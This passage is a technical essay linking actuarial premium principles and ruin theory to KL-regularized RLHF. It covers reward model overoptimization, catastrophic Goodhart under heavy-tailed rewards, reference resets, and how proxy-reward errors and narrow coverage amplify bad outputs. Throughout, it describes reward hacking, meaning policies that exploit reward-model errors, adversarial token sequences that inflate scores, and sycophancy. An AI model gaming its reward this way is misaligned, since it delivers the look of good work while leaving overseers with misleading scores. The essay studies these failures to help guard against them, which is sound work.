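Zehnwirth is right about any single risk whose moment generating function is finite near zero, because its premium approaches the expected claim as h shrinks. But an insurer chooses one h and applies it to many risks, and in that case Gerber is right. Zehnwirth's claim still partly holds if policies have a limit. If no claim can exceed b, the tilted variance is at most b²/4 and the loading at most hb²/4, which is €10 for a limit of €2,000 at the same h. His complaint about the loss function is reasonable if an actuary wants a forecast, but an insurer that wants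 a safety margin has good reason to give large claims more weight.

Likewise, a large β keeps the policy near the reference on most prompts, but not on a prompt whose rewards are spread widely enough. Clipping rewards to a range of width b limits the exact tilt's KL divergence from the reference to at most h²b²/8 on every prompt.

### Deriving h from a tolerated chance of ruin

Bühlmann (1985), in *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, derives the strength of the tilt from two quantities that an insurer's managers can discuss directly: the reserve R₀ and the probability of ruin ε that they will tolerate. Each year the insurer collects a fixed premium P, net of costs, and pays total claims S, which are independent from year to year and follow the same distribution. The insurer is ruined if its reserve ever falls below zero.

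1. For a given h, set P = (1/h) ln E[exp(hS)], the exponential premium for the whole portfolio. This makes the average of exp(h(S − P)) equal to one.
2. The expected value of exp(−h × reserve) then stays at its starting value, exp(−hR₀), from year to year.
3. At ruin the reserve is negative, so exp(−h × reserve) is greater than one. The probability of ruin therefore cannot exceed exp(−hR₀).
4. Setting exp(−hR₀) equal to ε gives h = |ln ε|/R₀.

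With a reserve of €10 million and a tolerated ruin probability of 1%, h is 4.6 divided by €10 million, or 0.46 per million euros. Because the reserve is an amount of money, h has the right units. The exponential premium is additive for independent risks, so the insurer can price each policy separately at the same h and collect the right total.

Bühlmann then asks how large the reserve should be. Investors want a yearly return i on it, so a larger reserve lowers the loading but costs more in dividends. Approximating the loading by (h/2) Var(S), he finds that the total premium is lowest when R₀ = σ√(|ln ε|/(2i)), where σ is now the standard deviation of total claims. At that point, the total loading is split equally between protection against ruin and dividends. His example portfolio has five type A policies and twenty type B policies, whose claims are exponentially distributed with means of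 5 and 1, respectively. Expected claims total 45, and ε is 1%.

| Required return | Reserve | h | Total premium | Premium, type A | Premium, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 129.19 | 0.0356 | 50.17 | 5.89 | 1.036 |
| 5% | 81.71 | 0.0564 | 53.17 | 6.41 | 1.056 |
| 10% | 57.77 | 0.0797 | 56.55 | 6.99 | 1.080 |

More demanding investors lead to a smaller reserve and a stronger tilt. If the insurer doubles the number of policies, the best reserve grows by a factor of √2 and h falls by the same factor, so every policyholder pays a smaller loading. The strength of the tilt therefore depends on the whole portfolio. Bühlmann criticizes actuaries who look for the correct premium for one risk without checking the total of all premiums.

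The exact figures depend on how Bühlmann defines safety. In a second version, the reserve earns interest and may go into debt as long as premiums can still cover the interest owed. The loading has the same form, but at a 1% tolerance its multiplier is 1.64 instead of 3.03. Bühlmann doesn't consider the two drastically different, although one loading is nearly twice the other.

A developer could apply the logic of this method by choosing a tolerable failure rate for the whole deployment and deriving h from it. But the developer has no equivalent of an insurer's reserve, the known amount of money the insurer can lose. To supply one, the developer would have to state how much harm a deployed model may do, in the same units as the reward.

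### Deriving the KL budget from preference data

In RLHF, the usual reason to limit the tilt is that the proxy reward contains errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, was the first systematic measurement of the limit. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

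R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL and a and b are fitted constants.

With b = 0 this is the normal law, with a = σ√2. If b is positive, the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and a developer who knew a and b could stop there. Larger policies gained less from the optimization but peaked at a similar KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward, as theory predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. In their setup, the penalty helped only by controlling how far the policy moved.

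*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards, and the curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for how a and b depend on it. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent normal draws with variance σ². Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A data set contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, which annotators may label with or without noise. No policy within a KL budget of K can then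 gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the bound for the normal case. The part with M comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response, and the highest of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) on average. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

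The recommended budget is about ln(pM). A smaller one wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy. Because of the logarithm, more data justifies only a slightly stronger tilt. For a roughly normal proxy reward with standard deviation σ and p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 and the largest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, while the matching β falls only from 0.27σ to 0.19σ. A developer cannot calculate a budget from the formula alone, because p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody observes it directly.

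The experiment testing the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. These preferences covered up to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, with 300 pairs of responses for each. The experiment then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. The largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, whereas the tilt of total claims in Bühlmann's portfolio has a KL divergence below 0.5 on a normal approximation.

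For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The line in √(ln M) explained 98.9% for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. When noise changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

These results are good evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because ln M and √(ln M) have almost the same shape over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The fits also concern the height of the peak rather than the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they do not directly test the recommended budget. On the four prompts examined, the gold rewards were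 not exactly normal, since low rewards were more spread out than high ones. Tests with human preferences and with trained policies are left for later work.

The methods differ mainly in the information that they need:

| Basis for the choice | Strength or budget | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated ruin | h = \|ln ε\|/R₀ | The reserve and an acceptable ruin probability |
| Market prices, as in Gerber and Shiu's option model | The h that reproduces today's stock price | A traded asset and its price |
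| Peak of the measured reward | The KL divergence at the peak | An evaluator more reliable than the proxy |
| Amount of preference data | K ≈ ln(pM) | The number of comparisons and how well they carry over |

### Repeated tilts add up

Developers sometimes train in rounds and replace the reference policy with the current policy after each one, which is called a reference reset. The strengths of successive tilts add, so if every round reaches its exact optimum, k rounds at strength h are equivalent to a single round at strength kh, with β/k in place of β.

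The sum of the KL penalties from each round understates how far the policy has moved from the original. With a normal reward, each round adds a penalty of h²σ²/2 relative to its own reference, but the divergence from the original policy after k rounds is k²h²σ²/2. After five rounds with hσ = 1, the penalties add up to 2.5, while the divergence is 12.5. The same thing can happen in insurance if an actuary tilts a claims distribution that a colleague has already tilted for caution.

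Zhu and colleagues call this accumulated tilting and blame it for reward hacking in image generation. They rewarded a model for rendering text correctly and updated the reference to follow the model during training. When the reference followed more quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images became plain text on flat backgrounds.

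Their main remedy is a second penalty for divergence from the original model. Let β₁ be the coefficient for the moving reference and β₀ the coefficient for the original. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the total strength after a round is

(β₁ × previous strength + 1)/(β₁ + β₀).

The strength of the tilt rises toward a limit of 1/β₀. With β₁ = 1 and β₀ = 0.1, the base values in the text-rendering runs, the strength is 0.91 after one round and approaches 10. The limit is only a rough guide to those runs, because Zhu and colleagues update the reference gradually and weaken the second penalty for images with low rewards.

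### Why resets can still beat a smaller β

If k rounds equal one round with β/k, a developer could skip the resets and lower β from the start. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026). They trained four language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to supply the preferences and evaluate the results. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary.

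| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched the gold rewards that resets achieved. A second experiment compared a run with β = 0.06 and no resets to a run with β = 0.3 and resets every 200 steps. Five rounds of exact tilting at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.06. At the point where the two runs should have been about equal, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Identical policies would have had identical gold rewards, so at least one run had not reached the exact tilt. Lowering β step by step while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

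Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Within each round, the gradient of the objective first grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They argue that long rounds steer the policy toward flat regions of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model hardly affect its score, and away from sharp peaks, which are more likely to be errors. Longer rounds did give better results. Resets made little difference to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The supporting proof assumes continuous responses and a normally distributed policy, assumptions that don't hold for language models.

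The advantage of resets carried over only partly to a second task, in which Qwen models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. For models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons, while an ordinary KL penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, did better than either, winning 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

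## Scores with heavy tails

The previous sections assumed that the moment generating function M(h) is finite. For some of the claims that worry insurers most, it is infinite at every positive h, so neither the Esscher premium nor the exponential premium gives a usable price. Similarly, in RLHF, if the proxy reward has a heavy enough tail, the KL penalty no longer limits how high that reward can go.

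### When the tilt exists

M(h), the average of exp(hX), is finite only if large scores become rare faster than exp(hx) grows. In *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013) study banks' losses from failed processes, people and systems, and call a loss heavy-tailed if M(h) is infinite at every h above zero. A distribution is light-tailed if M(h) is finite for some positive h. They give an equivalent condition, which is that the chance of exceeding x is at most C exp(−ax) for some positive constants C and a.

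Exponentially distributed claims are the boundary case. With mean m, their moment generating function is 1/(1 − hm), which is finite only for h below 1/m, whereas a normally distributed score allows any h. The type A policies in Bühlmann's portfolio have a mean of 5, so h must stay below 0.2. The strengths he derived, between 0.036 and 0.080, are within this limit.

Two standard models of large claims fail the test.

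- **Pareto.** The density falls like a power of x. Since exp(hx) eventually outgrows every power, the product of the two increases without limit and has no finite integral.
- **Lognormal.** The logarithm of the claim is normal, so the density is proportional to exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²))/x. Tilting adds hx to the exponent. However small h is, hx eventually outgrows (ln x)², and the integral again diverges.

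A lognormal claim has finite moments of every order, but an actuary cannot exponentially tilt it toward larger losses because the expectation of e^(hX) is infinite for every h > 0.

When claims have a heavy tail, the exponential premium is infinite. The Esscher premium is a ratio of two infinite quantities, so it has to be defined as a limit. Suppose the policy pays at most b, and let b increase. The total tilted weight grows without bound, but the weight on claims below any fixed level stays finite, so the tilted probability of a claim below that level falls to zero. The Esscher premium therefore also grows without bound.

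The premium can remain normal for a long time before this happens. Suppose a Pareto claim exceeds x euros with probability (800/(800 + x))³. Its mean is €400, as in the earlier examples, and h is 0.00001 per euro.

| Policy limit | Chance that a claim reaches the limit | Esscher premium |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 5 in 10 billion | €422 |
| €2 million | 6 in 100 billion | €70,600 |
| €3 million | 2 in 100 billion | €2.97 million |
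| None | | Infinite |

Raising the limit from €1 million to €3 million adds less than a tenth of a cent to the expected claim but multiplies the premium by about 7,000. With a tilt one tenth as strong, the premium still jumps, but at a limit a little above €30 million. Gerber replied to Zehnwirth that for any h, however small, some risk has a substantial loading. For an unlimited Pareto or lognormal claim, the loading is infinite for every positive h.

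### Models close to a heavy-tailed model

An actuary who does not fully trust a claims model may ask how large the expected claim could be under nearby models. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) examines this question for a KL ball, the set of all models within a fixed KL divergence κ of the original.

For a light-tailed model Q, the bound used earlier for a KL budget applies to any alternative P:

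E_P[X] ≤ (1/h) ln M(h) + KL(P‖Q)/h for every h > 0.

If M(h) is finite for even one h, the means of all models in the ball share a finite upper bound. If Q is heavy-tailed, the right-hand side is infinite for every h, so the inequality gives no bound.

Kruse and colleagues prove that no bound exists for lognormal, Pareto and similar models. They write the density of the original model as exp(−φ(x)), so φ measures how quickly the density falls. An alternative model with finite entropy then has a finite KL divergence from the original exactly when the average of φ under the alternative is finite. For an exponential model φ is linear, so the alternative must have a finite mean. For a normal model φ is quadratic, so the alternative must have a finite second moment. For a lognormal model φ grows like (ln x)², and for a Pareto model it grows like ln x. Both grow more slowly than x, so an alternative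 can have a finite KL divergence and still have an infinite mean.

The standard lognormal distribution, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, has a mean of 1.65. The distribution with density 1/x² on values above 1 has an infinite mean. Under this second distribution, ln x has mean 1 and mean square 2, so its KL divergence from the lognormal is only 0.92. A mixture that draws from the lognormal 99.9% of the time and from the second distribution 0.1% of the time also has an infinite mean. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the lognormal is at most a thousandth of 0.92, or less than 0.001. Mixing in even less of the second distribution brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes. Kruse and colleagues prove more generally that a small KL ball contains the same kinds of tail as a large one.

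This matters in practice because, they note, the lognormal is a default loss model under European insurance rules and international banking rules. They consider the infinite worst case overly pessimistic unless one accepts that the true mean might be infinite. They warn that an actuary with limited data can rarely tell which kind of heavy tail a loss has, and so cannot rule out the heavier alternatives. They propose replacing KL with another divergence, which a later section discusses.

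### Catastrophic Goodhart

In RLHF, the ball is centred on the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a small KL divergence from this policy does not limit the average proxy reward if the reward is heavy-tailed under it. For any target M and any ε > 0, they construct a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

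1. Choose a threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above t by a common factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down the rest.
2. This moves a probability of roughly c/t from ordinary scores to scores above t, so for large t the average rises by at least about c.
3. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) × ln(1/p(t)), where p(t) is the original chance of a score above t.
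4. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t. As t rises, the divergence falls to zero, while the gain of c remains. Since c can be any number, so can the gain.

The table shows the construction with c = 10 for a Pareto reward, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and an exponential reward with mean 1.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, Pareto reward | KL, exponential reward |
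|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average rises by about 15 in the Pareto case and 10 in the exponential case. With the exponential reward, raising the average by a given amount takes as much KL divergence through rarer, larger rewards as through common, modest ones. With a normal reward, the rarer, larger rewards require more divergence, because ln(1/p(t)) then grows like t². Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average reward, and the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero.

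The construction changes only a fraction c/t of responses, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average ends up no better than the reference policy's, while the proxy average can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In insurance, the same fact appears as an infinite exponential premium. The best value of the training objective is β ln Z, and if Z is infinite, no policy attains it, whatever β is.

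The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which would allow real improvement. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The divergence depends on how often a policy exploits an error, not on how large the error is, so the policy can raise its proxy reward by finding worse exploits without increasing the divergence. They support this concern with an informal model, not a proof.

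### What light tails guarantee

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that if V and X are light-tailed and V is unbounded, the average true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as β falls to zero, however large the errors are.

The theorem depends on V and X being independent under the reference policy. In that case the weight exp(h(V + X)) splits into exp(hV) exp(hX), and the second factor cancels from the average of V. What remains is

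E[V exp(hV)] / E[exp(hV)],

the average that a developer would get by tilting on the true reward directly. The errors still use up KL divergence, but they do no other harm. (For β to fall all the way to zero, the tails must also be thinner than exponential, since an exponential tail makes the tilt fail at a finite h.)

Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably violate independence, and they show that errors averaging zero at every level of true reward do not guarantee that optimizing the proxy keeps raising the true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. High proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, and the true reward stops improving. They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection still favours the best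 of the mediocre responses. With either limit, strong optimization achieves almost nothing, even though every tail is light.

In the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, the gold reward rose and then fell. If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain that fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between errors and quality, but they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

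### Selecting responses above a threshold

The problem can also arise if a developer drops the KL penalty and accepts only responses that score above some threshold t. Kwa and colleagues analyse this case, again with V and X independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true reward is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to its original level as t rises, because a very high total is then almost always due to one extreme error, which carries no information about V. If the error has a tail thinner than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

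Best-of-n resembles this kind of selection because it keeps a response from roughly the top 1/n of the distribution. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that under best-of-n the average proxy reward grows at most like a power of ln n, even when the tail is too heavy for M(h) to exist. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward stays finite, which the KL penalty cannot guarantee. But the threshold result suggests that most of its growth can still be error, so a bounded proxy reward does not mean a better response.

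### The objection that outputs are finite

Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a finite vocabulary and responses of bounded length. Any language model in use meets both conditions, so M(h) is always finite in practice. Kwa and colleagues concede in a footnote that the reward cannot be strictly heavy-tailed under these conditions. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

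A finite M(h) guarantees that the tilted policy exists, but not that it changes gradually with h. Suppose one output in a million scores 30 and all others score 0.

| h | β | Tilted probability of the output | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.8% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 14% | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 77% | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 98.5% | 29.6 | 13.5 |

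Lowering β from 2.5 to 2 changes the output from an occasional oddity to the usual response. There is almost no sign of this in the reference policy. The variance of the reward is 0.0009, so the small-h approximation, h times the variance, predicts a gain of 0.00045 at h = 0.5, when the actual gain is 23. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of containing the output. The general limit for clipped rewards is too loose to help, since with a range of 30 it allows a KL divergence of 28 at this strength. Best-of-n with n = 8,192 would return the output 0.8% of the time, even if the output scored 3,000.

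If an output has probability p and scores s more than everything else, it takes half the tilted probability when h is about ln(1/p)/s, which here is 13.8/30, or 0.46. The output stays rare as long as s is well below β ln(1/p), so the tilt is safe only if higher-scoring outputs are also sufficiently less likely. A distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense if it breaks this condition at high enough scores for every β. A finite set of outputs can break it at the β a developer uses, with much the same results for the developer.

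### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia rewards on random tokens and the Starling rewards on Llama's text both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens do not represent a reference policy well.

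Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only two or three points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. By the rule above, the sequence could not dominate the tilted policy until β fell below about 0.002. This result is reassuring about that sequence, but an exploit usually works for many similar sequences, and the risk depends on their combined probability. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

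Newer measurements on ordinary text also show light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 continuations from each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

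To test the effect of a heavy tail, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each proxy reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results with a KL penalty. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not affect best-of-n. If the original rewards have a normal tail, any power above 2 makes the tail heavy. As the policy moved away from the reference, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. High powers also increase every score above 1, so some of this effect may come from a stronger tilt at the same β.

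They then let the extremes arise on their own by training a policy to attack a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with raw token sequences, which need not form meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. Li and colleagues had found normal tails for a model in the same series, using a few thousand ordinary samples. The two findings are compatible because such samples contain no information about outputs that only an optimizer would find.

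Estimates of tail shape are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of scores that a toxicity classifier, not a reward model, gave to language models' outputs. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 observations beyond the threshold in each condition, or about 31,400 prompts per condition when the threshold marks off the top 5% of scores.

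The classifier's scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale the four models had indices from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. The shape of a tail therefore depends on the scale of the score, and for RLHF the relevant scale is that of the score in the exponent. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail model to check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. The errors in Zhou's study made light tails look heavy, so they give no particular reason to doubt the finding of light tails.

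"Heavy tail" can also mean that high scores are common, rather than that rare scores are enormous. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term this way. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. M(h) is always finite for such rewards, but the paper still finds exponential weights riskier when the tail is heavy, because errors among the top scores then have more influence.

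### Real extremes and false ones

The best-scoring responses may be poor even when the overall score distribution has a light tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, examined the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. They applied six reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

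If both groups have normal scores, the one with the larger variance eventually wins at the top. Best-of-n then improves at first and later gets worse, with the turning point near

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260 responses. Exponential tilting has the same weakness. The odds of a correct answer rise until h = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w² − σ_c²), which is 1.45 in this case, and fall after that. The reverse also holds: Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving when the combined scores are heavy-tailed, provided that the correct answers have the heavier tail.

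It therefore matters most whether the extremes come from the true reward or from the error. In insurance, they are usually real losses. Peters and colleagues list single losses such as Barings Bank's £1.3 billion in 1995 and Société Générale's €4.9 billion in 2008. Removing such losses from a model to keep M(h) finite would give a finite premium that ignores the events that ruin institutions.

In RLHF, a heavy tail may be a fault in the reward model, in which case the developer can compress or clip the scores without losing anything of value. Kwa and colleagues warn against doing this automatically. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading agent's rewards would penalize a large loss as much as a catastrophic one. When the true reward and the error are independent, selecting very high scores finds excellent responses if the true reward has the heavier tail, but is useless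 if the error does. The distribution of proxy rewards looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer has to judge the highest-scoring responses by some means other than the proxy.

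## How errors in the score change the tilted distribution

Even without heavy tails, tilting on a proxy reward can produce a bad policy. This can happen when the reward is bounded, roughly normal and right about almost every output. The damage depends on which outputs the reward scores wrongly, and developers often check a reward model on samples from the reference policy, which may contain almost none of those outputs.

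### Small errors

Suppose a developer adds a small error εg to the score r, where g assigns a number to each output. The average of any quantity f under the tilted policy is then

E_ε[f] = E_ref[f exp(h(r + εg))] / E_ref[exp(h(r + εg))].

Differentiating the numerator or the denominator with respect to ε brings down a factor hg. By the quotient rule,

dE_ε[f]/dε = h(E_ε[fg] − E_ε[f] E_ε[g]) = h Cov(f, g),

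where the covariance is taken under the tilted policy. So an error raises the average of anything that correlates with it among the outputs the tilted policy produces, and a stronger tilt makes the effect larger.

In the three-response example, the tilted probabilities are 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the policy's average true reward is 0.8. If the proxy scores the worst response 0.1 too high, this average falls by about 0.693 × 0.1 × 0.373 = 0.026. If it scores the middle response 0.1 too high, the average rises by 0.004, because that response's true reward is above 0.8.

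In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the companion formula for a change in h, which shows that the average of f changes at the rate Cov(f, r) as h rises. If f is the true reward V and the proxy is r = V + X, where X is the error, this rate is Var(V) + Cov(V, X). A stronger tilt therefore improves the average true reward until Cov(V, X) falls to −Var(V). For an exact tilt, curves like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton turn down at this point. A positive correlation between the proxy and true reward on reference samples guarantees only that a weak enough tilt helps.

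The true objective, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, is less sensitive to small errors. It is highest when the policy is tilted on V itself, so its slope there is zero and a small error lowers it by only about (h/2)ε² Var(g). This shortfall from the best possible value is called the regret. For the worst response in the example, the regret is 0.0009.

### Large errors

Scoring an output δ too high multiplies its weight by exp(hδ). At h = 10, an error of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 148 and an error of 1 by 22,000, so the approximations for small errors no longer apply. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive an exact expression for the regret. Let Δ = V − r be the correction to the proxy, and let π_t be the policy tilted on r + tΔ. As t goes from 0 to 1, π_t moves from the proxy's optimal policy to the true optimum.

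1. Let A(t) be the logarithm of the normalizing constant of π_t. Its first derivative is h times the average of Δ under π_t, and its second derivative is h² times the variance of Δ.
2. Any policy falls short of the best objective by 1/h times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, as the first section showed. The regret is therefore KL(π_0‖π_1)/h.
3. Averaging the log-ratio of the two policies under π_0 gives KL(π_0‖π_1) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0).
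4. This is the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion, which equals the integral of (1 − t)A″(t) from 0 to 1.

Hence

regret = h ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(Δ) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under π_t. Only the variance of the error matters, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The factor 1 − t gives more weight to policies near the proxy's optimum. The reference policy does not appear in the formula, so a small error on its samples limits the regret only if the policies along the path produce similar outputs.

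### A judge that looks accurate

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a case in which almost all of the reference policy's outputs are good. Suppose 1% are bad. The true and proxy rewards are both 0 for good outputs, but for bad outputs the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. On reference samples, the proxy is exactly right 99% of the time and its mean-squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs.

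After tilting, the probability of a bad output is 0.01e^h/(0.99 + 0.01e^h). The error has a variance of 0.0396 on reference samples, and the last column of the table shows the regret a developer would predict from that variance.

| h | Bad outputs under the tilted policy | Regret | Prediction from reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.02 | 0.10 |
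| 10 | 99.6% | 1.45 | 0.20 |

At h = 5, the variance of the error under the tilted policy is 0.96, 24 times its value on reference samples. At h = 10 it is only 0.018, because nearly every output is bad and has the same error. The regret comes mostly from policies further along the path, where good and bad outputs are about equally common. Checking only the final policy can therefore also mislead. An absolute rating would reveal that its outputs are bad, but a comparison of two of them would almost always be between two bad outputs.

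If the errors are instead spread evenly, so that the proxy is never wrong by more than ζ on any output, the variance of the error is at most ζ² under every policy, and the integral gives a regret of at most hζ²/2. With ζ = 0.2, the mean-squared error can be as high as 0.04, the same as before, but the regret at h = 5 cannot exceed 0.10. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same dependence for algorithms that learn the reward while acting on it, where an error of at most ζ on every output adds regret of order hζ² per round. This limit on the error is hard to guarantee for a language model, since no developer can check every output.

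### The coverage bound

Let ρ be the distribution from which a developer draws outputs to check, and let C be the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all policies on the path. The variance of the error under any π_t is then at most C times its variance under ρ. Since the integral of 1 − t is one half, Dandapanthula and colleagues obtain

regret ≤ (h/2) × C × Var_ρ(Δ).

C is large when the tilted policies often produce outputs that are rare under ρ. In the example at h = 5, reference samples give C = 60, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error variance below 0.0007. If half the checked outputs are good and half bad, C is at most 2 and a variance of 0.02 is enough.

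Under both conditions, the proxy's scores for bad outputs can be wrong by almost 0.3. The developer can find the problem more easily in the second case, where about 50 of 100 checked outputs are bad, than in the first, where about one is.

### Envelope sampling

In practice, a developer does not know in advance which outputs are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who can afford a few expert labels, uses them to correct an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score outputs), and then trains a model against the corrected judge. They ask which outputs the experts should label.

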